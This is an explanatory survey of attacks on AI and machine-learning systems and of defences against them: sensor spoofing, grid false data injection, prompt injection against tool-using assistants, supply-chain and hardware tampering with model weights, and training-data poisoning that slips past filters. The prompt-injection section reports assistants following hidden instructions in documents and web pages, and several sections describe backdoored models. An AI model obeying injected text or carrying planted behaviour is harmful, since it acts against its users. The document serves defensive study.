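These results are reassuring, but they cover only one kind of attack on a few cars, at low speed and in good light. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, though their calculations suggest that false signs are the greater danger. For one published method, tested on academic models that the attacker had not seen, they estimated a success rate of 12.4 per cent for hiding a stop sign and 64.2 per cent for making one appear. A car that brakes for a nonexistent stop sign could also cause an accident.

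The rest of the driving system can also keep a detection error from affecting how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70 per cent misdetection had no effect when researchers tested them on a full system with tracking, planning and control.

### False signals to lidar and cameras

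Some attackers target the sensor itself. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so an attacker with a laser near the road can create false reflections without touching the car. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes real-world tests on vehicles that find their position by comparing lidar scans with a map. The attack shifted the position estimated by all three of the popular algorithms tested by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used only carefully placed flat mirrors, with no electronics, to redirect the lidar's own beams. This made open-source driving software behave dangerously.

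Whether an attack succeeds depends on the surroundings and the car's other sensors. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) report in *D-SLAMSpoof* that conventional lidar spoofing often fails in cities and indoors, where a scan contains many features to match. Their version works there, but they could detect it by comparing the lidar's result with readings from the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces each attack from the sensor to the car's movement. For example, erasing an object from the lidar's view causes a collision only if the attacker keeps the false signal going almost continuously at close range and the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors.

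Cameras are open to similar interference. *AD²* (2026) lists attacks that blur the image by using sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, and others that distort it with electromagnetic signals. The attacker must get a transmitter close enough to affect the hardware, but needs no access to the car's software.

### False readings in power grids and plants

Power grid operators cannot measure everything, so software estimates the whole grid's state from the available meters. It then checks whether each reading fits the estimate. Suppose one line brings 100 megawatts into a substation and two others carry away 60 and 40. If an attacker changes the 60 to 80, the numbers no longer add up, and the software can reject the bad reading. If the attacker also changes the 100 to 120, the numbers add up again and the false readings pass the check.

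This is a false data injection attack. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, by Liu, Ning and Reiter, introduced the attack and showed that someone who knows how the grid is configured can coordinate false readings to introduce arbitrary errors into parts of the estimate without failing the check. The main difficulty is getting control of enough meters, because power that enters one substation has to leave another, and the false readings must be consistent with the genuine ones.

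Many later studies assumed that the attacker could alter every reading or had a detailed model of the grid. Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, dropped both assumptions. Their simulated attacker saw and changed only the readings of compromised sensors, and learned from past readings how these vary together. They tested the attack on a standard model of a 300-node grid with 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the sensors compromised. On average across the four cases, the attack evaded machine-learning detectors 84 per cent of the time and distorted the apparent distribution of load by 22 per cent. It passed a conventional check for bad data 83 per cent of the time. The average includes the case where every sensor is compromised, so it probably overstates how well the attack works with only a tenth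 of them.

The estimator in this example is a set of physical equations, and only the detectors are trained models. But misleading the estimator has the same consequences as misleading a trained model, because operators use its estimate to decide which power stations to run and to identify overloaded lines.

In industrial plants, a trained model often monitors the sensors for signs of trouble, and an attacker who is already disturbing the process alters readings to hide it. The attacker has less freedom than someone editing an image, whose pixels can change independently, because sensor readings have to fit together. A tank that fills while its inlet shows no flow looks wrong. Even so, altering a few sensors may be enough. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites experiments on a water-treatment system in which researchers hid real attacks by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.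 Replaying old normal readings was much less effective, and worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95 per cent of the monitor's input. The paper also proposes an attack that changes when network data reaches the monitor and leaves the readings themselves unaltered, so a plant that protects only the values of its readings would still be exposed.

Physics-based checks are limited by where the sensors are. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports an audit of 36 physical attacks on the water-treatment system, in which rules about how its readings should relate to each other flagged only 13 to 16. Some of the missed attacks affected stages of the process that had no meter.

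### Language models that read data as instructions

Prompt injection exploits a related weakness in language models, which can mistake data for instructions. The manipulated input doesn't need to be subtle. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) gives a harmless example. Two AI assistants were asked for worked answers to an algebra quiz. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but the file also contained a hidden problem that software could read. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the hidden problem anyway. The algebra was correct, but whoever wrote the document had changed the task without the user's knowledge.

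An assistant that can send emails or make payments could do real harm in the same way. An attacker needs to control only one source that the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email, a shared file or another program's output. Criminals are already trying this. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

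Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured how well recent models resist a persistent attacker. They built 100 simulated tasks in which a model uses software tools and one tool returns text that the attacker controls. The attacker was a group of AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per task to trigger an action the user had not requested. The most robust of the seven models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood all attempts in 87 per cent of the tasks when the limit was 150 attempts and in 66 per cent when it was 320. Three open-weight models withstood them in only 1 per cent.

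The researchers had switched off the extra defences that normally surround the Gemini models, so real products may do better. Most of the unwanted actions were also harmless in themselves, which gave a model fewer signs of an attack. But Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models ran the attack, so a model that scores well against today's attackers could do much worse once they have stronger models.

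As with road signs, an attack that works on one model may fail on another. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to frontier models such as GPT-5. Attacks transfer more easily from more robust models to less robust ones. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition to attack 13 models, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), and the attacks that beat the most robust model also worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the others.

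Attackers can also plant text in a collection of documents that a model searches before it answers. The planted text may contain an instruction, but a false statement can be enough if the model relies on whatever it retrieves. *ToxicRAG* (2026) defines the attacker's problem much like the evasion formula, as choosing a single document per question to maximise the chance of the desired wrong answer. The search must select that document, and the model must then favour it over the genuine documents retrieved with it. In an earlier experiment cited by *TRIS* (2026), five planted texts per question were enough for a success rate above 90 per cent.

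Unlike poisoned training data, a manipulated document leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the document removes the cause. Until then, it can affect every user who asks a related question.

### What a requirement has to specify

The first section gave an invented requirement that a sign reader be correct 99 per cent of the time when an attacker can cover up to a twentieth of a sign. The requirement specifies the attacker's access and the size of the change, but it tests only the model. If a car has 20 independent chances to see a false sign and remembers any sign it sees, a 1 per cent error rate at each chance gives an 18 per cent risk that it sees the false sign at least once. A much higher error rate might be acceptable for real stop signs, since the car has to recognise each one only once. The requirement should therefore cover what the car does, including the effect of its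 memory, its other sensors and any independent limit on its speed.

For other systems, the same three elements take different forms:

| System | Attacker's access | Size of the change | Result to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader in a car | The sign, but not the car | Share of the sign covered | Whether the car stops or keeps to the real limit |
| Lidar | A place beside the road | Extent and duration of the false signal | How far the car leaves its lane |
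| Grid or plant monitoring | A stated share of the sensors | Number of altered readings and how far each moves | Whether operators or controllers take a harmful action |
| Language model with tools | Text that the model will read | Length of the text | Whether the model takes an action the user did not request |
| Document search | Permission to add documents | Number of documents | Share of answers that repeat the false claim |

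The size of a change to the input matters because some defences, such as randomised smoothing, guarantee that the model's answer will stay the same only if the change is below a stated size. A size limit restricts prompt injection much less, because a short sentence can carry an instruction. In the tests that the security company Gray Swan ran for *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every injection point had to accept text of any length. A limit on the number of attempts is more useful. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

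The requirement also has to specify the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 documentation, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts to mislead it in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. With the safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1 per cent.

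## How do attacks on infrastructure change or stop an AI system?

An attacker who cannot poison a model or mislead it with altered input may still be able to break into the software and machines that run it. A company's chatbot, for example, sends its requests through software packages and often a gateway to a server, which loads the model's files into memory. The server depends on firmware (the built-in software that starts and manages the hardware), memory chips, and a building with power and network connections. An intruder at any of these points might alter the system's decisions, halt the service, or steal passwords and keys that open other systems.

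### Software packages

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that passes an application's requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other providers. Developers download it about 3.4 million times a day. It needs its users' keys for those providers, which makes it attractive to thieves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python developers install packages.

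Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a program that scans software for security holes. A scanner has to read almost everything in the environment it checks, including passwords. In late February, attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build process and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. But it didn't replace them all at the same time, and it later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

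On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to replace nearly every release of the component that runs Trivy in other projects' pipelines, the automated sequences that test and publish software. The altered component collected secrets from each pipeline, then ran the usual security scan and returned normal results. The stolen secrets included the credentials the group needed to publish its own versions of LiteLLM.

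In the first malicious version, the attackers' code ran when the LiteLLM gateway started. In the second, published 13 minutes later, it ran whenever any Python program started, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. The code searched for more than 50 kinds of secrets, including cloud passwords and AI providers' keys, and sent them to the attackers. It also contained a bug that started runaway processes until machines ran out of memory. A researcher at the company FutureSearch found the malicious code by accident while testing a plugin that installed LiteLLM automatically. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have gone on for days or weeks. PyPI blocked both versions after about three hours.

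Removing the package did not end the attack. The stolen keys worked until their owners replaced them. The malicious code had also installed a separate background program that restarted with the machine and checked the attackers' server about every 50 minutes for new code to run. Where the victim used Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the malicious code tried to install the same program on all of them. Victims therefore had to rebuild the affected machines and replace every secret those machines could read.

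Figures for the scale of the attack measure different things. At 3.4 million downloads a day, developers would download about 425,000 copies in three hours, but many of those would be older, clean versions, and one machine can download a package repeatedly. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines were exposed. Those numbers are compatible if each organisation had about 170 pipelines on average. When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used any of the stolen credentials.

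The attackers meant to steal access and caused the crashes by mistake. Trend Micro does not report that they altered any model's answers, though someone who can run programs on a gateway could rewrite the requests and replies that pass through it.

An organisation that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided both malicious versions. But waiting would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, unless the organisation made exceptions for them.

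### Gateways and exposed services

Attackers can also break into a gateway that is already running. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM gateways. The intruders collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access, and mined cryptocurrency.

Cryptocurrency mining uses computing power that the owner pays for, and it can slow the service. Controlling a gateway could be much more useful to an intruder. A gateway often chooses which model answers a request, and it may add the operator's standing instructions, so an intruder could change the system's decisions without altering the model.

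Attackers can also use an exposed service to change the model itself. Researchers did this through a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The flaw let them reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, and make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. They used DNS rebinding, in which a web page gets a visitor's browser to contact services on the visitor's private network. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in August 2026.

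A private network is poor protection for a service that has no password. Operators should require authentication even for internal services. They can also give each application its own key, with a spending limit and access to only the models it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one application can spend less and reach fewer models.

### Model files

Organisations that download a finished model rely on everyone who handled it before them. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 study from Microsoft (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues), discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can hijack coding agents, models that write software and run commands. This can let an attacker run a program on the victim's machine (remote code execution).

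The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through web text had to survive all later training. Minnich and colleagues study attacks during post-training, which are easier because a buyer may use a poisoned checkpoint without training it further. The attacker could be the model's publisher or someone who breaks into the site that distributes it. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, suffered an intrusion in July 2026.

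In some file formats, a malicious model file can contain program code that runs as soon as someone loads it. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, prevent this, but the file can still contain a backdoor in the model's weights, because the weights are numbers too.

A planted behaviour in a chatbot produces bad text, which a person may notice before acting on it, but a coding agent can carry out its own output immediately. The operator can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, an environment with no passwords and a short list of permitted network addresses. If the planted behaviour is to download the attacker's program, the download fails. A sandbox helps less if the planted behaviour is to write insecure code, because that code leaves the sandbox as part of the agent's normal work.

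### Firmware and the host machine

Many servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor separate from the main one, through which administrators can reconfigure the machine or update its firmware even when it is switched off. Some also have a data processing unit (DPU), which handles network and storage traffic. Security software running on the main processor is largely unable to detect an intruder in either one.

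In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium used an NVIDIA computing platform to demonstrate that an intruder could change a model's weights remotely. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's site, describes the demonstration as a partnership with NVIDIA. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

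An operator normally checks a model's files before loading them, but this attack alters the weights afterwards. Once loaded, the weights are part of a running system, and a component with enough privileges can change them, according to an Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). The files on disk remain correct, so checking them again does not detect the change.

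Small changes in a model's output may be more dangerous than absurd answers. The report gives the example of a coding model that develops a bias towards weaker certificate checks, which programs use to confirm what they are connecting to. According to *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, so an attacker may not need to reach the BMC or DPU.

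The demonstration assumed a lot of access. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting, the attacker must control the DPU or BMC, and the relevant protections must be off. Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute, but that presumably excludes the time needed to gain that access.

Eclypsium sells protection for AI infrastructure, so it gains if customers worry about this kind of attack. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. NVIDIA, which has just announced its own security platform, replied that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium says the effectiveness of these protections depends on how operators configure them.

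The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often data centres leave the protections off, which neither company's statements settle. One relevant protection is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a different attack that also needs the IOMMU to be off, and notes that it is off by default in the machine's start-up settings. A careful operator may well have turned it on.

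An attacker could realistically get into a BMC. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres, and nine working exploits. It warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker hidden, long-lasting access to a whole fleet of machines. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping BMCs on a separate management network, updating their firmware promptly and switching on the memory protections.

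### Memory faults

Some attackers need only permission to run their own programs on the same graphics card (GPU) as the victim. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Accessing one row of cells very frequently can make charge leak from the neighbouring rows until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a separate NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000.

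They found only eight bits that flipped in the four memory banks they tested, but a single bit can be enough. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction M:

weight = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M / 1024)

If the highest bit of the exponent changes from 0 to 1, E rises by 16 and the weight is multiplied by 2^16 = 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, which outweighs the other values as it passes through the network. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by less than a thousandth of its value.

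Lin and colleagues tested four of the flips on five well-known image classifiers. They made up to 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, and shifted the model in memory each time so that the flip hit a different weight. Two of the flips landed on the highest exponent bit. In the worst case for each model, they reduced average accuracy from 71 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve with the test's 1,000 categories. One model's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Eight attempts were usually enough. The other two flips landed in the fraction and had almost no effect.

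A classifier that gets nearly everything wrong is useless, so in practice this attack halts the service if somebody is checking the answers. In a car or an industrial plant, even the first few wrong answers could do harm. The bit flips in this experiment were too crude to make a model give one particular wrong answer, but earlier research had shown that carefully chosen flips can insert backdoors.

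The recommended remedy was error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra check bits that let the card detect and correct a flipped bit. On the A6000, ECC uses 6.5 per cent of memory, about 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, and slows machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent. Because of this overhead, systems leave it off by default.

ECC no longer looks sufficient. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports a way to produce about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with ECC off, compared with 16 in the first study. With so many flips, two or more sometimes land in the same small block of memory. ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but with three it may change the data to another wrong value without raising an alarm.

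With error-correcting code (ECC) memory switched on, the new attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. An attacker who kept this up could therefore put the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time (20 of every 80 minutes). The researchers also gained full control of the host machine with ECC on, which would let an attacker alter decisions or steal access. The ECC results come only from the A6000, because the three other card models they studied were in a cloud that did not offer ECC.

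The researchers bypassed ECC on a real card, so Kaspersky's commentary *GPUThor* is too dismissive when it says the attack can do this "in theory". But the attacker must be able to run programs on the same card as the victim, and many operators don't share their cards with strangers. The 2025 study also found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, so the danger to the largest models is uncertain.

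The IOMMU does not solve the problem either. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that another attack on the A6000 took over the host with the IOMMU on. Giving each customer a whole card keeps customers' data apart, so one customer can't corrupt another's model in this way. It doesn't help if the attacker is already running a program on the victim's machine.

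### Sites, power and network

An attacker who knows nothing about AI can still cut the power or the network, or damage the cooling. The immediate effect is that the service stops. The weights on disk normally survive a power cut, and a training run can continue from its last checkpoint, so the developers lose only the work since then. If the program saves a checkpoint every hour, they lose half an hour of computing on average.

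The effect of an outage depends on where the model runs. A model that reads road signs on a car's own computer keeps working when a data centre fails, but a control room that relies on a model in the cloud needs a safe way to keep operating or shut down without it.

Operators often spread a service over several sites, but this protects it only if the sites have enough spare capacity. Suppose three equal sites each run at 80 per cent of capacity and an attacker disables one. The other two would have to run at 120 per cent, so they would be overloaded. For the service to survive the loss of any one site, each site has to stay below about 67 per cent in normal operation. The sites also need separate power supplies and network routes, or one attack could disable them all.

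An outage can change an AI system's decisions indirectly, because an overloaded operator may send requests to a smaller model or skip a slow safety check. Either may be reasonable in an emergency, but an attacker who knows about the fallback could cause an outage to attack the weaker system. Operators should therefore test the fallback against attacks too.

### What signing, hashing, measured boot and isolation can detect

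A cryptographic hash is a checksum for which it is practically impossible to create a different file with the same value. Comparing a file's hash with the recorded value won't reveal a change, though, if the attacker can replace both the file and the record.

Signing addresses this weakness. NVIDIA signs each model in its catalogue by listing a hash for every file, including the weights and configuration, and putting one digital signature on the whole set. Anyone with the company's public certificate can then check that the files are complete and unaltered. Like a matching checksum, a valid signature doesn't rule out poisoning during training, and a thief who has the developer's signing key can sign an altered model.

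Checking how a package was made can catch some attacks that checking its signature alone would miss. The LiteLLM attackers bypassed the project's usual release process and uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. Users who required proof that a package came from that process could have rejected the malicious versions. The check would have failed if the attackers had taken over the release process, as they did with Trivy.

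Measured boot applies hashing to the start-up of a machine. Before each stage of start-up runs, the stage before it computes its hash and adds this to a record in a protected chip:

new record = H(old record, H(next stage))

H is the hash function. Each record depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious firmware that loads later can't erase evidence that it loaded. Another machine can compare the final record with the expected value and, if they differ, withhold weights and passwords from the server. The method works only if the first stage is trustworthy, and it covers only the components included in the measurement. It can't detect changes made after start-up or flaws that were already in the firmware when its maker released it.

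Isolation mainly prevents attacks or limits their effects, although a blocked attempt to reach forbidden memory can leave a useful log entry. Isolation methods include sandboxes, the IOMMU and confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a program's memory even from the machine's administrator. The *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires access to its unencrypted weights and inputs. Encrypting them on disk and in transit is therefore not enough, and the protection has to extend to the processor that does the calculation, usually the GPU.

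| Attack | Hash | Signature | Measured boot | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a model file after release | Detects it if the recorded value is safe | Detects it | Misses it unless the file is part of the measurement | Can keep the intruder away from the file |
| A thief publishes a malicious package through the developer's account | Misses it if the value comes from the same account | Misses it if the thief can also sign | Misses it | Limits which secrets the package can reach |
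| A developer signs a poisoned checkpoint | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Limits what an agent can do |
| Someone replaces firmware before start-up | Misses it if only model files are checked | Detects it if the machine checks firmware signatures | Detects it if that firmware is part of the measurement | May fail, because firmware often controls it |
| Someone alters weights in memory | Misses it unless repeated on the memory itself | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks some routes |

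An operator can detect changes to the weights in memory by recomputing their hash at regular intervals. If a server answers 100 requests a second and checks its weights every ten minutes, an altered model could give up to 60,000 answers before the next check. More frequent checks reduce that number but take computing time away from the service. The check also has to run somewhere the intruder doesn't control, because an intruder who has taken over the host could make it report the original hash.

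## Which defences against poisoning and manipulated input work?

A poisoned model can carry a valid signature, and checking a model's weights doesn't detect manipulated input such as an altered road sign. To resist these attacks, developers have to change how they select data, train the model or run it. Researchers have proved for a few such defences that an attack below a certain size cannot change the model's answer. For most, there are only test results showing how much the defence reduced the success of particular attacks. Developers can also keep records of their data and models, which don't stop an attack but make it easier to investigate.

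Proofs are valuable because attackers adapt. Many defences against altered images seemed to work, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

### Training many models and letting them vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi describe a way to limit how much any one training example can affect the answer:

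1. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k groups, using nothing but the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by k and used the remainder as the group number.
2. The developer trains k separate models, one on each group.
3. In use, every model votes on the input, and the system returns the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

An attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one group, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18 that a sign says "stop". Each vote the attacker turns reduces the lead of 14 by two. After six changes, "stop" still wins by 26 to 24. After seven, the vote is 25 to 25, and "stop" wins only if the tie rule favours it. In general, a result with a lead of d votes is certain to survive this many changes:

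d / 2, rounded down, if ties go to the winner

(d − 1) / 2, rounded down, if they do not

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may be assigned to a different group from the original. The guarantee in the road sign case therefore covers only three altered images.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain and however much the attacker knows. It also covers poison already in the training data. If the models vote 32 to 18 for "stop" and at most six of their training examples are poisoned additions, they would also have chosen "stop" without those examples.

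With more groups, the attacker has to change more votes, but each model learns from less data and makes more mistakes, so the votes are more divided. How much poison the method can tolerate depends heavily on how hard the task is. For handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 additions or removals. For German road signs the figure was 20, and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it was nine. The guarantees were much stronger against attackers who can change only the labels, because every model can then safely learn from all the images and only the labels have to be divided into groups. This version tolerated 176 false labels for the road signs and more than 300 for CIFAR-10.

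There may be a limit to how much better any such defence can get. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if a model needs n clean examples to become accurate, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples at most proportional to N/n. The same ratio appears in voting, because groups of n examples give N/n models, and even a unanimous vote survives changes to only half of them. The paper proves the conjecture in several special cases. If it holds in general, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

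Splitting the training data among many models and having them vote looks unpromising for language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To rule out any effect from that many added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models, and all of them would have to agree. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each, which at the same ratio is enough for only 26 million parameters. Models that small write badly, and 500 of them would rarely agree on the next word.

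Extra clean data helps this defence, although it made almost no difference in the ordinary training that Souly and colleagues studied. With twice as much data, a developer can train twice as many models of the same quality and tolerate about twice as much poison.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, later obtained stronger guarantees by letting the groups overlap in a controlled way. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the guarantees against false labels. The original method assumes that one change is always enough to turn a model's vote. If the developer can prove that some of the models withstand several false labels, the attacker needs more false labels to overturn the result. The paper's method finds the combination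 of votes that would overturn it with the fewest false labels. The number of steps is proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of models. For ten classes and 50 models that is about 25,000 steps, which take a computer almost no time, although the developer must first certify each model.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to data whose items are linked, such as the nodes of a network. The guarantee holds as long as an item's group doesn't depend on any other item, because poisoning one item then affects only one group. All of these guarantees are for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, so they don't cover large language models that write free text.

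### Adding noise to the input

Randomised smoothing protects against small changes to the input, also by a kind of vote. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs one model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the model gives its most common answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change smaller than the certified radius R can alter the result:

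R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is about 2.33 for a probability of 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5 and these two probabilities, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number.

The proof considers the worst model that fits the observed probabilities. Altering the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift does most damage if the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to it. Even then, a change of size s reduces the probability of the leading answer only to

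Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − s / σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. In the example, a change of size 0.5 can reduce 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and the leading answer loses its majority only when the change reaches 1.16. The argument requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it applies to networks of any size. But the radius is also the largest that anyone can prove from the two probabilities alone.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 covers turning one black pixel white, or changing 1,000 pixels by about 8 of the usual 256 levels. The attack on a linear model described earlier, which changed each of 1,000 features by 0.01, has a size of only 0.32. But a sticker that covers a twentieth of a 224 by 224 pixel image and changes each covered pixel by half the brightness range produces a change with a size of about 25, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It also doesn't cover instructions hidden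 in text, since inserting a sentence isn't a small change to a list of numbers. The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, so if the training data was poisoned, the answer may be wrong both before and after the change.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of the images at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. At the noise level that worked best for a radius of 3.0, the system correctly classified 44 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 67 per cent at the lowest noise level.

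Developers also have to train the model on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier methods on CIFAR-10, measuring the size of a change as the sum of the individual changes. At a radius of 0.5, one of these methods certified 69.8 per cent of the images when the model had trained with noise and 10.2 per cent when it hadn't, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten categories.

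The main practical obstacle is computing time. Nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate them from samples. *RRISE* (2026) reports that this takes up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. The Laplace-bridged method is almost ten times faster than standard smoothing and certifies more images. A tenfold speedup would cut the time to about 11 seconds, which is acceptable for testing a product before release but too slow for certifying each sign as a car approaches it.

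Sampling also leaves a small chance that the system certifies an answer it shouldn't. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids this with a network whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. This makes the guarantee certain, with no need for noisy copies. The method works for models with billions of parameters, but the guarantee still covers only small changes, so it wouldn't stop a sticker either.

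### Why data filters can miss poison

A developer who filters out poison before training avoids the backdoor and a wasted training run. Filters work well against crude poison, which contains odd strings or harmful text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters against poison that looks like ordinary training data.

The researchers told one language model, the teacher, to feel positively about a target (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. The teacher answered general prompts from a public collection of 52,000, and the researchers then deleted every answer with a recognisable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. In a typical item, the teacher converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°".

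The researchers fine-tuned four main student models on this data: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They then asked each student, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite leader, religion and so on. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target, but those trained on the poisoned data often did, even when teacher and student came from different companies. The attack also worked on three further models, with success rates from 6 to 96 per cent.

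Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the data. One was only a control, which removed 10 per cent of the examples at random. The main tests also covered two filters that look for unusual word frequencies, two that use a language model as a judge, and a defence that has another model paraphrase every answer. One of the judges received a full description of the attack, including the target. The remaining five defences, which the researchers tested on fewer models, were four statistical methods for finding outliers and a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of answers that named the target was:

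| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

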